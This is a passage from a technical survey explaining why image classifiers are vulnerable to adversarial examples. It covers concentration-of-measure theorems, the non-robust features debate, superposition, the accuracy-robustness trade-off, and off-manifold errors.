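where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The proof relies on an old result in geometry. Among all error regions of a given size, the one furthest from the average point is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off the sphere. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.045. A cap with 1% of the sphere therefore starts only 0.104 above the equator, and nearly all points lie within 0.13 of the equator. Even in the best case, then, a classifier with 1% errors has one about 0.10 away from the average point. To double that distance,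 it would have to reduce its error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

They compared this limit with 60 trained networks, covering three architectures and five training set sizes. The measured distances were close to the limit for all of them, even an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. So the networks' errors were about as far from typical points as errors of that total size can be.

The theorem does not make adversarial examples unavoidable on the spheres, because a classifier with no errors has none. Gilmer and colleagues trained such a classifier using a simple network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

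α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1

Here z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. Training on an unlimited supply of new points put every coefficient in this range. With one million training points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside it, yet the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. On a random point, the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out, but an attacker can move the point towards a direction whose coefficient is outside the range. Another run started from a perfect network and continued training. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors.

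Dimension mattered as well. When they trained the two-layer network on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

### Theorems for other distributions

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody generalised the argument in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018). Their theorem covers Lévy families, which are sequences of distributions whose concentration functions shrink quickly as the dimension grows. For inputs with n independent values, an attacker needs to change only √n of them, up to a constant factor. They use the error-region definition, so the theorem assumes that the classifier already makes some errors.

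Dohmatob proved a related result for distributions that satisfy a transportation-cost inequality, which is another way to express concentration. MNIST may not satisfy it, but Xiong and colleagues note that robustness on MNIST dropped suddenly as the perturbation grew.

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi dropped the requirement of an initial error and assumed instead that a smooth generator produces the images from a vector of independent normal values. Suppose that vectors a distance r apart always give images at most L·r apart, and that a classifier assigns half of the images to each of two classes. Under a normal distribution, at most 1 − Φ(r) of the probability lies more than r away from a set that has probability one half. Each class corresponds to such a set, so at most 2(1 − Φ(r)) of the images are more than L·r away from an image with the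 other label. For r = 2 this is less than 5%. A vector of 100 normal values typically has a length of about 10, so a step of 2 is fairly short. The altered image also comes from the generator, so it remains in the support of the distribution.

How much this implies for real images depends on L, which can be large. A single smooth generator also produces images that pass gradually from one class into another. If real classes occupy separate regions, as some evidence on the manifold hypothesis suggests, such a generator is a poor model of them.

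Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, needed neither an initial error nor a generator. They made three assumptions about inputs in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ:

- The classifier assigns a label to every point of the cube.
- The class in question gets at most half of the cube's volume.
- The probability density of that class never exceeds some number U. (A density spread evenly over the whole cube equals 1 everywhere.)

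A random input from the class is then either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The exponent used here comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a misprint in the original statement. In the proof, all points with other labels together fill at least half of the cube, so enlarging that region by ε leaves very little volume outside it. The probability that a point from the class lies in this remaining volume is at most U times the volume.

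If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U is 2, and a perturbation of size ε = 1 is enough to attack at least 98.6% of inputs in any dimension. On a 32 × 32 colour image, a perturbation of this size changes each pixel value by about five brightness steps on average.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the norm. Shafahi and colleagues also give the bound 1 − 2U·e^(−k²/n) for attacks that can change only k of the n values, but by any amount. With U = 2 and 3,072 values, changing 136 of them is enough for 99% of inputs. For the ℓ∞ norm, the guarantee on the cube is much weaker, and they show that this isn't a flaw in the proof. In the earlier example in which one pixel decides the label, for instance, most inputs are out of an ℓ∞ attacker's reach.

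The theorem also applies to a perfect classifier, whose "adversarial examples" must be inputs that belong to another class. In that case, it proves that classes with such spread-out densities are close enough for a change within the given budget to take an input from one class to another. If people can still recognise nearly all photographs after changes of that size, the densities of real classes can't be this spread out.

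### The limits of these theorems

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples (2019)* objects to the whole approach. The theorems rely on the fact that, in high dimensions, most points of a "blob" lie near its boundary. But natural images are a special selection of points, and if they all lie near the middle of their blobs, the theorems can't explain why attacks on them succeed.

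Shafahi and colleagues discuss a similar way to avoid the bound. If images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, their density is infinite and the bound gives no information. They reply that adding a little random noise to every pixel would give the data a positive volume, so the theorem could be applied to the noisy images. This reply is weak unless there is a lot of noise. With noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the density can still be as high as about 16ⁿ, far too high for the bound to be useful.

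Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether high dimension is itself the problem by replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. Ordinary networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but they proved that the best achievable robustness does not get worse. If every classifier for the original digits fails at a budget ε with some probability, every classifier for the enlarged digits fails at bε with at least the same probability, and the reverse is also true. This holds because resizing the images lets a classifier for one size work on the other. Since the ℓ2 length of the image also grows by a factor of b, the relative size of the attack stays the same.

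As this theorem predicts, each doubling of the image's width roughly doubled the size of the perturbation needed to fool adversarially trained networks. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool than networks trained on digits enlarged to almost the same number of pixel values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 photographs, which spreads each class more widely and lowers U.

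### Localization and separation

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what a distribution must look like for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer involves localized distributions (they call them "concentrated", but this isn't concentration of measure). A class is localized at rate a if some set S holds at least 1 − δ of its probability and has a volume of at most

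C · e^(−an)

for some constant C. They proved that if a classifier has a robust error of at most δ against ℓ2 attacks of size ε, at least one class must be localized at rate ε. Let A be the region that the classifier assigns to that class. Only inputs at least ε inside the boundary of A are safe. In a ball of radius 1, shaving a layer of thickness ε off A leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume. With ε = 0.01 and n = 3,072, that is about 4 parts in 10¹⁴, and nearly all of the class has to fit into it.

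The localization condition is easy to meet. Pal and colleagues assume that no attack leaves the ball, so the data must lie at least ε from its surface. This assumption alone confines the data to a share (1 − ε)ⁿ of the ball's volume, regardless of the classifier. Even random static meets the condition, because the cube of all possible images fills only about e^(−0.73n) of the smallest ball that contains it. Evidence that photographs are localized is therefore only weak evidence that a robust classifier for them exists.

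Localization isn't sufficient either, since all classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of its probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ then exists. It gives label k to every point within ε of Sₖ but not within ε of any other class's set.

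One of their examples is on a sphere, where the earlier theorems seem most pessimistic. One class occupies a small cap around a pole, with the angle from the pole evenly distributed between 0 and 0.1, so the class gets denser towards the pole. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat boundary along the edge of the cap separates the two. In 100 dimensions, an attack of size 0.01 can push a tenth of the first class across the boundary and almost none of the second, which gives a robust error of about 5% if the classes are equally common. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues is uninformative here because the density at the pole is infinite.

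These results show that a robust classifier exists without giving a general way to find it. Pal and colleagues built one for data near a collection of low-dimensional flat surfaces. It represents each input as a combination of a few training images and takes a vote among their labels. They compared it on MNIST with a network protected by randomized smoothing, a standard method that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. They could certify the new classifier's answers for some large changes that fooled the smoothed network. The comparison favours the new classifier, because they searched only among changes for which its answer was already guaranteed. Smoothing gives a guarantee against some other changes for which the new classifier fails.

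Real image classes seem to be separated. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distances between classes in four image datasets and found them far larger than the usual attack budgets. If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that labels each point by the nearest class will not change its answer when an image is altered by less than r. The paper also constructed networks that were both accurate and robust on some of these datasets, to prove that such networks exist. But it measured distances only between images in the datasets, and a class also includes images that nobody has collected, some of which may be closer to another class.

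Even if a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of distributions in which the sign of the first coordinate determines the label, but an attacker can easily flip that sign. The remaining coordinates also determine the label, through a rule that differs from one distribution to the next. Anyone who knows the rule can classify with 100% robust accuracy, because rounding these coordinates undoes the attack. A simple learning method always reaches 100% clean accuracy by using the first coordinate. But every learning method has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over the family, because the samples contain too little information about the rule. This is a stronger result than that of Schmidt and colleagues, in whose Gaussian model robustness only requires more samples.

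### Measuring concentration on MNIST and CIFAR-10

If natural images were as concentrated as points on a sphere, every error region containing 1% of images would be close to most images. Gilmer and colleagues found a counterexample for MNIST by making a flat cut across the direction in which the digits vary most, placed so that 1% of the digits lie beyond it. The average test digit was 6.59 away from the region beyond the cut. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to the nearest error they could find was only 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached about 5.0, although its error rate was higher, at 1.4%. MNIST therefore allows much more robustness than the sphere does.

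The direction of the cut matters because MNIST digits are spread widely in some directions and narrowly in others. A cut across a narrow direction had only 0.01% of the digits beyond it, yet the average digit was 0.084 away from it. A network whose errors lie in narrow directions can therefore be very accurate and still easy to fool.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of search into a general method in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. The method looks for the region that has at least a given probability but grows as little as possible when enlarged by ε. It searches only regions with a simple description, but allows more complex ones as the sample grows. They proved that the estimate then converges to the true concentration. In most settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best robust networks of the time fell far short of the robustness that concentration allows.

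Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, improved on the earlier method by searching among error regions bounded by a flat cut. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they found a region with a robust error of 6.3%, compared with 18.1% for the earlier method at the same minimum clean error. Concentration alone therefore permits a robust accuracy of at least 93.7%, about 20 points above the best confirmed network on RobustBench. They concluded that concentration of measure is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these datasets.

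A flat cut through CIFAR-10 is an unrealistic set of errors, because real classifiers tend to fail on ambiguous images. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) therefore considered only error regions whose images have uncertain labels, and chose the uncertainty threshold so that these regions resembled the errors of leading networks. This lowered the estimated limit on robustness in every setting they tried, which suggests that the kinds of images classifiers get wrong explain part of the gap between that limit and the robustness classifiers achieve. However, the result depends on the chosen threshold and describes current networks better than others that might be built.

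### The same images at different resolutions

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are too small to show how concentration changes with resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied this by shrinking larger images to several sizes. They used three datasets: VegSeed (photographs of vegetable seeds), Food-30 (photographs of dishes) and ResynthDB (pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator).

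They first estimated how localized the classes are. For each class, they drew a box around all its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and computed the rate

λ = − ln(volume of the box) / n

On VegSeed, the average rate rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. It rose from 0.82 to 2.27 on Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 on ResynthDB. If the volume of a class shrinks like e^(−λn), its greatest density U must be at least e^(λn), which ruins the bound of Shafahi and colleagues. For 32 × 32 colour images and a rate of 0.80, the bound stays below zero until

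ε ≈ √(0.80 · 3,072 / π) ≈ 28

But a change of 27.7 is enough to turn any image of this size plain grey, so the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only when the attacker can make changes large enough to erase the picture completely.

The estimated rates are rough. At 96 × 96 pixels an image has 27,648 values, and the box has zero volume unless a class has more images than that. VegSeed has only 300 per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed the originals to make at least 30,000 versions per class. They describe this as a numerical device and do not claim that it samples the true distribution. Three hundred originals can't represent all photographs of a kind of seed, so the box may be too small. It may instead be far too large, because a box fits loosely around a curved surface.

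The number of images also distorts the comparison between resolutions. At 32 × 32 there are about ten images per dimension, but at 96 × 96 there is barely more than one, which makes the thinnest directions look thinner than they are. For independent Gaussian data, this effect would add about 0.4 to the rate at the higher resolution and almost nothing at the lower one. Some of the remaining rise occurs because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases. The inevitability bound would be useless for these images even at a much lower rate, so correcting for these effects would not make it useful. But the rates don't show that the classes are well separated, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider such separation practically impossible to check for natural images.

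They then trained and attacked 192 networks, combining four architectures, four types of training or defence, four resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and the three datasets. For each network, they searched for the smallest change to each image that fooled it, and recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and more than 20 on ResynthDB from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400.

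Forcing a particular wrong label took larger changes than causing any wrong label. On VegSeed, the mean squared change was 3.8 times as large at 64 × 64 and 2.25 times as large at 400 × 400. On ResynthDB, the ratio rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that the relative difference in the size of these changes vanishes in high dimensions. Their proof uses the two-step argument above, enlarging the target label's region until it fills half of the cube and then enlarging it again. But the theorem assumes a bounded density, and their measurements suggest that real images violate this assumption.

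Whether high-resolution images are easier to attack depends on how one measures the attack. The total ℓ2 size of a change is the square root of n times the mean squared change, and n grows about 39-fold from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. For the most robust networks, the total size went up on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Total ℓ2 size, 64 × 64 | Total ℓ2 size, 400 × 400 |
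|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The increase was not steady, and it didn't occur for every network. For an undefended ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the total size of the change fell from about 0.29 to 0.16 on ResynthDB. The change per pixel is the better guide to what a person would notice, and by that measure attacks became easier. If robustness had kept pace with image size, as in the theorem about enlarged digits, the total would have grown by a factor of 6.25, but it grew by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.7.

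The data distribution is unlikely to be the whole reason for this shortfall. A classifier can shrink a 256 × 256 image to 64 × 64 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, then apply a network trained on small images. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so this classifier should be about as robust per pixel as the small-image network. On VegSeed, the best network for small images withstood a mean squared change about nine times as large as the best network for 256 × 256 images did. Shrinking the image first would reduce clean accuracy somewhat, and the comparison is approximate because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues resized their images by interpolation. They leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the shortfall, but this gap suggests that what the networks learn from the extra detail contributes to it.

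## Predictive patterns in the data that people do not notice

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that natural images contain many highly predictive patterns that people don't notice and that a small change to the pixels can reverse. On this account, an attack works by replacing the faint patterns of one class with those of another. Since these patterns also predict the labels of new photographs, a network that relies on them would be vulnerable even if it had not overfitted its training data.

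### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and with f scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, they distinguish:

- Useful features: the average of y·f(x) over the data distribution is at least some ρ > 0, so the feature is correlated with the label.
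- Robustly useful features: the average of y·f(x + δ) is still at least some γ > 0 when an attacker chooses the worst permitted change δ for each input.
- Useful, non-robust features: the feature is useful on natural inputs, but the attacker can make the average negative.

These definitions build on an artificial distribution in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018). The first number in each input, x₁, equals the label y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. Each of the other d numbers is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, any one of these numbers is almost useless for predicting the label, but their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label's 99.9% of the time.

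By the definition above, x₁ has a usefulness of 0.90 and the scaled average has a usefulness of 0.95. An attacker who can change every number by 0.06 reduces the usefulness of x₁ only to 0.84, but can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which changes the scaled average's usefulness to −0.95. So x₁ is a robust feature and the average is a non-robust one, although the average is the better predictor on natural inputs.

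### Keeping only the robust features

Nobody can list all the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues let a network select them. They built a "robustified" version of the CIFAR-10 training set as follows:

1. They adversarially trained a network and treated the values in its last hidden layer as the robust features.
2. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same values in that layer as x.
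3. They gave the adjusted image the label of x.

The random starting image has nothing to do with this label, so only the features that the robust network uses should predict the labels in the new set. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images without any attacks during training. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. All accuracies below are for the original test images, with attacks limited in the ℓ2 norm:

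| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing the data alone made an ordinarily trained network partly robust. Networks with other architectures also became partly robust, so the images were not simply encoding the weights of the first network. Some of the remaining gap to adversarial training arises because the robustified training images differ from ordinary test images. At ε = 0.25, robust accuracy was about 62% on test images that had gone through the same procedure, compared with 48% on ordinary test images.

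The robustness is limited and depends on the attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and measured 18.9% robust accuracy for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure. They report 12.4% in one test with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, but this attack is also larger because it allows changes of up to 0.87 in the ℓ2 norm.

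### Learning from labels that look wrong

The robustified set shows what happens when non-robust features lose their usefulness. To find out whether non-robust features are enough on their own, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which practically every image appears to have the wrong label:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each image, they chose a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list, so that every cat had the target "deer" and every dog the target "frog".
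3. They used PGD to make a small change that led the network to choose the target class. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, or roughly two brightness steps per pixel value.
4. They labelled the altered image with the target class and trained a new network from scratch on these images.

They tested the new networks on unaltered images with their correct labels. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

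| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who learned from the training set in the last row would call cats "deer" and get nearly every test image wrong. The pictures labelled "cat" in that set showed another animal, with barely visible changes that had pushed the first network towards the answer "cat". Yet the network trained on this set classified 43.7% of natural test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. It gave the shifted label, which the visible content of the training images suggests, for only 16.2%. The changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in natural images of the target class.

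When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to produce the changes, the result reversed. The new network gave the correct label for 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. This control suggests that the information came from the non-robust features of the ordinary network. The networks trained on relabelled images also reached 44% and 55% on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, so they had learned more than the quirks of the usual test set.

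Non-robust features can also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, even those with no training images in common. Networks that learn from the same distribution tend to pick up the same predictive patterns, so reversing a pattern fools all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set with shifted labels. The architectures that learned most from it were also, when trained normally, the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made for the first network.

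People may be able to detect some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people had to guess which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they chose the computer's label at a rate well above chance. But even if people can use a pattern when asked to guess, they may not use it when they normally recognise a cat.

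### Real information in an unnatural image

A perturbation can carry information about the data distribution and still produce an image that the distribution would never generate. In the relabelled set, for example, a visible cat appears with the faint patterns of a deer, which both occur in nature but perhaps never together.

A model with two Gaussian classes, which Ilyas and colleagues also analysed, makes this easier to see. Inputs with label y have mean yμ and covariance Σ, and the most accurate classifier is

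C(x) = sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives a large weight to directions in which the data vary little. Suppose that, in one direction, the class means are at +1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. In a second direction, the means are at +0.03 and −0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.01. The weights are then 4 and 300, and an input at the centre of the positive class has a score of 4 + 9 = 13. Moving it by 0.05 toward the negative class in the second direction lowers the score to −2 and changes the predicted class.

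The narrow direction is informative because the classes differ along it. But the altered input is five standard deviations from the centre of its own class and about four from that of the other, so it would be rare in either. With many narrow directions, such an input could be practically impossible. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, a version of this model is least vulnerable when the variance is the same in all directions.

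An attack that uses non-robust features can stay inside the distribution. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker can leave x₁ unchanged and shift the other numbers by 0.06. The result looks exactly like a natural input from the other class with the wrong x₁, and 5% of natural inputs have the wrong x₁. The relabelling experiment doesn't measure where the altered images lie, so its result is compatible with the dimpled manifold model's claim that they lie just off the manifold.

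### Leaks and bugs

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on these experiments. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the attack may also strengthen robust features slightly. If the target labels are random, the visible content of the images is useless for predicting them, so even a faint trace of a robust feature can help. Goh took ten robust features from a linear model and trained a classifier on only these. It reached 23.5% test accuracy with the random-target set and 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, with the shifted-label set. Robust features therefore account for some of the 63.3% accuracy in the random-target experiment, and Goh's test gives only a lower limit on how much. This objection does not apply to the shifted-label result, because there the robust features point to the wrong class.

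Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that do not teach a new network the target class. He suggested that the gradient used in an attack has a part along the data manifold, which carries features, and a part off the manifold, which is essentially random. To isolate the random part, he trained ten more networks f₁, …, f₁₀ on CIFAR-10 and looked for changes that reduce

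L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The attack pushes the prediction of the attacked network f towards the target class and the predictions of the other ten networks towards the original label y. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it worked on f for 98.6% of images but fooled a newly trained network in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on the new examples gave the correct label for 2.5% of test images and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned from what the pictures visibly showed. Adversarial examples can therefore exist without useful features of the target class. The new examples may still contain faint features of the original class, because the second term in the formula rewards those. This means the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the off-manifold part.

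His results with ordinary PGD also show that the original finding depends on the attack. With the ℓ∞ budget, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one (40.4% against 23.7%). With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, it gave the correct label slightly more often (33.2% against 27.3%).

Another of Nakkiran's examples has no non-robust features in any intuitive sense. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple rule withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. But after a network had memorised 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could make it misclassify almost every test image. The cause here is overfitting, since the network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

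Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing bugs such as overfitting won't eliminate them all. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer to other networks and that new networks can't learn from them, as one would expect if shared features are what make transfer and learning possible. Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network might be copying the old one. They answered that a network with a different architecture can't copy the weights, and that although it can copy the features, these would help on natural test images only if they were predictive.

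### Whether the features help other learning methods

The relabelling experiment uses supervised learning, or learning from labelled images. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are also useful to methods that learn without labels. They used the hidden-layer procedure to build robustified and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, and trained networks on them in four ways: supervised learning, contrastive learning (matching altered copies of the same image), filling in hidden parts of an image, and removing noise with a diffusion model. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images.

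The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that only a particular way of learning can exploit, not "real" features.

This conclusion uses a stricter standard than the original definition, which requires only a correlation with the label. Training without labels does little to make a method encode a faint pattern instead of the much stronger visible content. In the non-robust images, that content comes mostly from the random starting image, so it doesn't help the linear classifier either. The low ratio therefore doesn't refute the relabelling result. But the poor carry-over limits the explanation based on shared features, because networks trained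 on the same images need not become vulnerable to the same changes.

### Superposition inside the network

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store what they learn. They define a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with n units can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions. It can represent many more features if their directions are not quite perpendicular and only a few are active at a time, an arrangement called superposition.

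The cost is interference. If a feature with direction fᵢ has activation aᵢ, each overlapping feature fⱼ also appears to be active, by an amount

aᵢ · ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩

On natural inputs these false activations are usually small, and the network can suppress them with a threshold. An attacker can make them add up. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, activating each by 0.1 makes the target appear active by 0.5. The attacker can repeat this in the next layer.

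Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was present, since rarer features can overlap with less interference. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attacks, though vulnerability dipped where pairs of features shared an axis in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. But some robust networks withstood attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition, so the pattern of overlaps seems to matter too.

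Gorton and Lewis could not measure or control superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a small number of features. For a given number of active features, the approximation was more accurate when the classifier was more robust, which they take as a sign of less superposition. PGD images also activated more features than clean ones, averaging 351 against 126 in the last stage of the network.

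The evidence from ResNet18 is indirect. A classifier that has stopped using non-robust features has fewer features to store, so the account of Ilyas and colleagues could also explain why its activations are easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't tell how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in real networks. The two accounts are compatible, and each leaves some observations unexplained:

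| Observation | Non-robust features in the data | Superposition in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Networks learn correct labels from relabelled adversarial images | Explained: the changes contain predictive patterns of the target class | Possible: the changes may combine parts of useful features, but Gorton and Lewis did not test this |
| Adversarial examples carry over between architectures | Explained: the networks learn the same patterns | Explained only if separate networks overlap their features in similar ways |
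| Nakkiran's adversarial examples do not carry over | Not explained | Possible: the overlaps may be peculiar to one network |
| Black and white squares become vulnerable | Not explained; overfitting is the likely cause | Not clearly explained, since one feature is enough for the task |
| Attacks activate many extra features in the network | Not predicted | Predicted |

### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

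If the best predictors in the data are non-robust, a network that gives them up loses clean accuracy. This is one possible reason why robust CIFAR-10 models lag about 12 points behind the best ordinary model. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in their distribution the loss is unavoidable. If x₁ is right with probability p, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

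δ · p / (1 − p)

against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of at least 2η. For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The proof uses the fact that x₁ is wrong in 5% of natural inputs. An attacker can shift the other numbers in the remaining 95% so that they look exactly like those inputs but have different labels. A classifier has to treat both groups alike, so each percentage point of clean accuracy lost allows a gain of at most 19 points in robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. This limit remains even with unlimited data, unlike the one in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, which comes from a shortage of samples.

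With real images, the effect depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training images but reduced it when there were many. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller perturbations could fool the more accurate ones.

The theorem holds only for distributions in which the robust features do not fully determine the label. If x₁ always matched the label, a classifier could use it alone and be perfect with or without an attack. Ilyas and colleagues give an example of this kind, in which ordinary training still produces a non-robust classifier because a non-robust feature is also predictive. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore that feature without reducing its accuracy. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured large distances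 between real image classes, which suggests that photographs may be closer to this case. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and note that networks might rely on non-robust features even where a perfect robust classifier exists.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) also attributes the trade-off to the training distribution, but it focuses on what happens when the conditions of use change. A network then loses accuracy because it relied on correlations that no longer hold. Non-robust features, however, can remain predictive on newly collected photographs, as the CIFAR-10.1 result shows, and fail only when someone deliberately reverses them.

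Superposition would instead explain the trade-off by a property of the network. Letting features overlap allows a network to store more of them, so reducing the overlap to gain robustness leaves room for fewer features. The trade-off should then be smaller in a wider network. But Ding and colleagues' wider CIFAR-10 network was no more robust on test images, so a lack of room can't be the only obstacle.

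## Why classifiers err just outside the data manifold

Non-robust features are patterns in the data, but another group of explanations starts from the directions in which the data contain little or no pattern. Training inputs that all lie near a low-dimensional surface determine how a classifier behaves along that surface, but they give it almost no information about how to behave a short distance off the surface.

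### A linear example

Suppose inputs have D coordinates. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the rest are always 0. A linear classifier multiplies the coordinates by weights, adds the products and predicts the sign of the total. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so it never changes a weight whose coordinate is always 0. Suppose training brings the first weight to 1, and the others keep their random starting values, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The classifier then labels every natural input correctly.

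An attacker who moves along the data axis has to cover a distance of 1 to reach the decision boundary, where the label changes. The shortest route runs along the weight vector w instead, and its length is

1/‖w‖ ≈ 1 / √(1 + 0.01 · (D − 1))

The shortest distance to the decision boundary is 0.71 for D = 100 and 0.18 for D = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. For D = 3,072, the shortest path is about 80° from the data axis, so it is almost entirely off-manifold. A change of about 0.004 in the ℓ∞ norm is enough to reach the boundary. A random step of length 0.18 would typically move the score by only 0.02, so a test with small random noise would miss the problem.

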